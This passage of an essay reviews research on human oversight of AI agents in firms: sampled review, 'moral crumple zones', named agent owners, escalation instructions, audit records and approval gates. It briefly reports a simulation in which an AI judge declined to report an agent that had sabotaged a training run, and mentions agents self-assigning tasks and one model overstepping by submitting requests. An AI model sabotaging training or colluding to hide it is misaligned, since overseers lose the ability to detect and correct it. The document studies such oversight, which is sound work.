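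They propose three remedies, each with a drawback. The firm can limit the agent to the number of payments people can check, which here is 160 a day for one clerk. That preserves individual responsibility but gives up much of the benefit of automation.

An organisation can also make someone responsible for a batch of decisions or for the whole system. A supervisor could check a random 40 of a day's 400 payments in two hours. If eight of the 400 are wrong, she has a 57% chance of finding at least one, so she would probably discover a recurring fault within a few days. But on average she would find fewer than one of the eight. Sampling therefore works well for detecting small, repeated errors but poorly for catching a single payment that could bankrupt the firm. If 20 of the payments are unusually large or go to new accounts, a clerk could spend ten minutes checking each and finish in under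 three and a half hours.

The last option is to let the system decide and treat its mistakes as the organisation's liability. Romanchuk and Bondar acknowledge that this gives up on individual responsibility for each decision.

### When the reviewer takes the blame

Governments often require human oversight without evidence that it works. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Drawing on research into how people use algorithms, Green concluded that people cannot reliably do what these policies expect, partly because they tend to rely too heavily on an algorithm's advice. The policies then create a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors shift accountability to junior staff. Participants in all three of Yan's groups reported a high degree of control, which is consistent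 with Green's point about false security.

Green discusses tools such as risk scores for judges and social workers, and he uses "oversight" to mean a person's judgement about a particular decision. His criticism therefore applies to a clerk who approves each of an AI agent's payments, but not to a treasurer who caps the agent's spending. Unreliable review can also be worth having if it saves more than it costs.

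He does not want governments to abandon human oversight and leave decisions to algorithms. Before using the algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing, with evidence that any proposed human oversight works, and get public approval. A firm could gather similar evidence by hiding 50 invoices with known errors in the clerk's normal queue over a month. If she finds only ten, the firm should redesign the approval step before counting it as a safeguard.

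Such a reviewer can become a "moral crumple zone", a term that *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) takes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology and the people behind it, at the operator's expense.

One of her cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the instrument that operators used instead gave a misleading reading. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that set off the accident and had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

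Elish acknowledges that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects to an account that blames only them and leaves out the managers, designers and regulators. She chose well-known accidents to illustrate the idea, so they don't show how often people blame the wrong person.

The clerk with 400 payments to approve could easily end up in this position. Her name is on every approval, so if a payment is wrong, the log is evidence against her but not against the manager who set her workload. To prevent this, the firm should record how many requests she had that day and what the screen showed her. It should also let her leave a payment unapproved without penalty when she hasn't had time to check it.

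### Do named owners make a difference?

People who govern AI in companies want agents to have owners. Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten practitioners and experts for *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, and almost all agreed that a firm first needs an inventory of its agents that records who owns each one and whether it is still active. Some companies have thousands of agents, many built by employees without technical training. Interviewees feared that an agent might keep giving itself new tasks with no clear owner to switch it off.

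They were also concerned about inherited permissions. An agent often runs with the access of the employee who created it. If a nurse who is allowed to read patients' records builds an agent and shares it with a colleague who isn't, the colleague can get the same information by asking the agent. An owner who knew both what the agent could read and who was using it might notice this, but a reviewer who sees one request at a time probably wouldn't.

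Elsayed and Jones also draw on a survey of 370 executives involved in AI governance. About 80% rated automatic safeguards that block policy violations as critical or highly critical, and 76% said the same of audit trails. For human oversight of high-impact decisions, the paper gives only the share who rated it highly critical (40%), so this figure can't be compared directly with the other two.

The paper reports interviewees' opinions about what firms need, and both researchers work for Credo AI, which sells governance software. The researchers propose an "agent card" that lists each agent's owner, tools and autonomy, and suggest that governance platforms generate it automatically. The interviewees' concerns are plausible, but the paper does not measure whether firms with inventories have fewer incidents or stop faulty agents sooner.

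There appear to be no studies comparing firms that have named owners for their AI agents with firms that don't. A simple comparison would be hard to interpret, since firms may appoint owners mainly for their riskiest agents or after an incident. A large company could run a better test by first appointing owners in a randomly chosen half of its departments. After six months, it could compare how long each half took to stop a faulty agent and how many complaints each left unanswered. For now, the case for owners rests on the argument that someone must have both the power to stop an agent and the duty to explain its mistakes, and on individual failures in which nobody had both.

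### Escalation and instructions to the agent

Firms can also try to build responsibility into the agent's instructions, for instance by telling it when to stop and ask. Johnson and Naimi (2026), in *When Agent Governance Helps*, tested their own framework on simulated healthcare administration. They added an operating procedure of about 5,200 characters to the agent's task and kept the model, tools and handbook the same. They mainly measured the share of cases the agent completed correctly.

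| Model and task | Without the procedure | With the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, requesting an insurer's approval for treatment | 6 of 25 | 10 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, same task | 3 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, same task | 7 of 25 | 7 of 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, managing patients' care | 6 of 24 | 2 of 24 |
| Qwen3.6 (a smaller model), two tasks combined | 2 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

The effect varied with the model and the task. Gemini did better at requesting approval but clearly worse at reviewing approval requests for an insurer. Qwen completed four of 20 cases when the procedure was replaced by a single sentence telling it to check that its changes had been saved. Johnson and Naimi suggest that long instructions take up limited capacity that a weaker model needs for the task. With so few cases, the differences between one, two and four successes could easily be due to chance.

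Instructions specific to each case helped more. Opus 4.8 completed 17 of 25 approval requests when given a description of what a complete result would contain. It completed 12 without the case-specific facts. The researchers had refined the descriptions on the same 25 cases, so part of the gain may not carry over to new ones.

The procedure told the agent to bring each case to its correct final status, which seems to have encouraged one model to submit requests it should have held back. Telling the model it could override a recommendation made no difference. But when the researchers rewrote the passage to present refusing, gathering more information and escalating as equally valid outcomes, the model's score on one such case rose from zero to full marks. An invoice agent told to clear the queue by five o'clock may similarly ignore a rule to ask about conflicting bank details. To prevent this,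 the firm could count a justified question to the clerk as finished work.

Despite its title, the experiment provides little evidence about formal responsibility. Johnson and Naimi measured completed cases, not harm or whether anyone could explain a failure, and they did not test the framework's human-approval gates or its evidence log. Instructing an agent also does not give any person a duty to act. An agent can follow its instructions by escalating a problem to an inbox that nobody reads, which does not make the firm safer.

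### Records and later review

A record doesn't prevent faults by itself, but a reviewer can use it to find faults that no single approval would reveal. DeBardeleben recommends that auditors review a series of decisions to see whether an agent's reach is growing or its actions are becoming harder to reconstruct. For example, a manager might raise the invoice agent's payment limit from €500 to €1,000 in March, to €2,000 in May and to €5,000 in July. Each increase may look reasonable alone, but an auditor who sees all three can ask who decided to raise the limit tenfold.

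Interviewees in Elsayed and Jones's study wanted records of the permissions an agent had when it acted and of the reasoning behind its decisions. The permission records are easier to trust than the model's stated reasoning, although the reasoning can help with debugging.

Because people have too little time to read the records, firms may want another AI model to do it. This can work if the reviewing model notices what the first one missed. But DeBardeleben describes a simulation by Anthropic in which an AI judge declined to report an agent that had sabotaged a training run, because the judge shared the agent's objection to the training. He recommends testing the controls, for example by introducing a risky change to see whether the monitor catches it and whether staff can reverse it under pressure.

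Later review is most useful when the firm can still repair the damage or prevent a repeat. An auditor who finds that an agent paid a supplier twice can ask for the money back. If the agent published employees' salaries, she can find out why and stop it from happening again, but she can't undo the disclosure.

### Mandatory approval or better means of intervention?

Anthropic's case against requiring approval for every action is strongest when requests come too often for people to have time to judge each one, and when people can usually correct mistakes afterwards. To intervene effectively, they need a clear view of what the agent is doing, a delay before its actions take effect and a way to stop it.

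Mandatory approval is most justified when an action is rare and irreversible. If an agent can export a customer database in two seconds, no monitor will react in time. Supporters may also value a signature because it identifies someone who must explain the decision, but this is a good reason only if that person had enough information and time to decide and could have refused. The rule must also be hard to skip, since the usual second sign-off apparently didn't apply when Kiro changed a live system at AWS.

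Some actions need neither approval nor monitoring, because the firm can prohibit them. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that first blocks forbidden actions, then allows low-risk ones and sends only the rest to a person, based on how reversible and damaging each action is. Hossain and colleagues tested an automatic version of the first step. When their monitor blocked both violations and cases with too little evidence, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43% to 5%, and the agent completed slightly fewer legitimate tasks. For the invoice agent, a firm might divide the actions as follows:

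| Action | Suitable control | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reading invoices and drafting memos | Occasional sample checks | Errors are cheap and easy to correct |
| Scheduling routine payments that staff can cancel until 5 p.m. | Monitoring, a daily limit and a way to stop the run | There are too many to check individually, but there is time to intervene |
| Changing a supplier's bank details | Approval by someone who has phoned the supplier | It is rare, and one error can divert many payments |
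| Making a large payment to a new account | Approval by two people | The firm may never recover the money |
| Sending the supplier file outside the firm | Automatic block | The agent never needs to do it, and a tired reviewer might consent |

Sorting actions this way takes work, and mistakes in either direction cause problems. Nobody checks a bank-detail change if the firm treats it as routine, but clerks will get used to clicking "approve" without checking if the firm treats every memo as dangerous.

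Controls on low-risk agents can easily cost more than they save. Suppose a read-only agent looks up 300 purchase orders a day, and a clerk spends 16 seconds approving each lookup. The approvals take 80 minutes a day, which costs €40 at €30 an hour. If 1% of the lookups are wrong and each wastes €2 of staff time, catching every error would save only €6 a day. The clerk would also have 80 fewer minutes to check payments that can do real damage.

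Such an agent still needs an entry in the firm's inventory listing its owner and permissions. Writing each entry might take ten minutes, or about 33 hours for 200 agents. The entry would be of little use while the agent can only read purchase orders, but an engineer can use it to find out whom to ask before giving the agent a payment tool.
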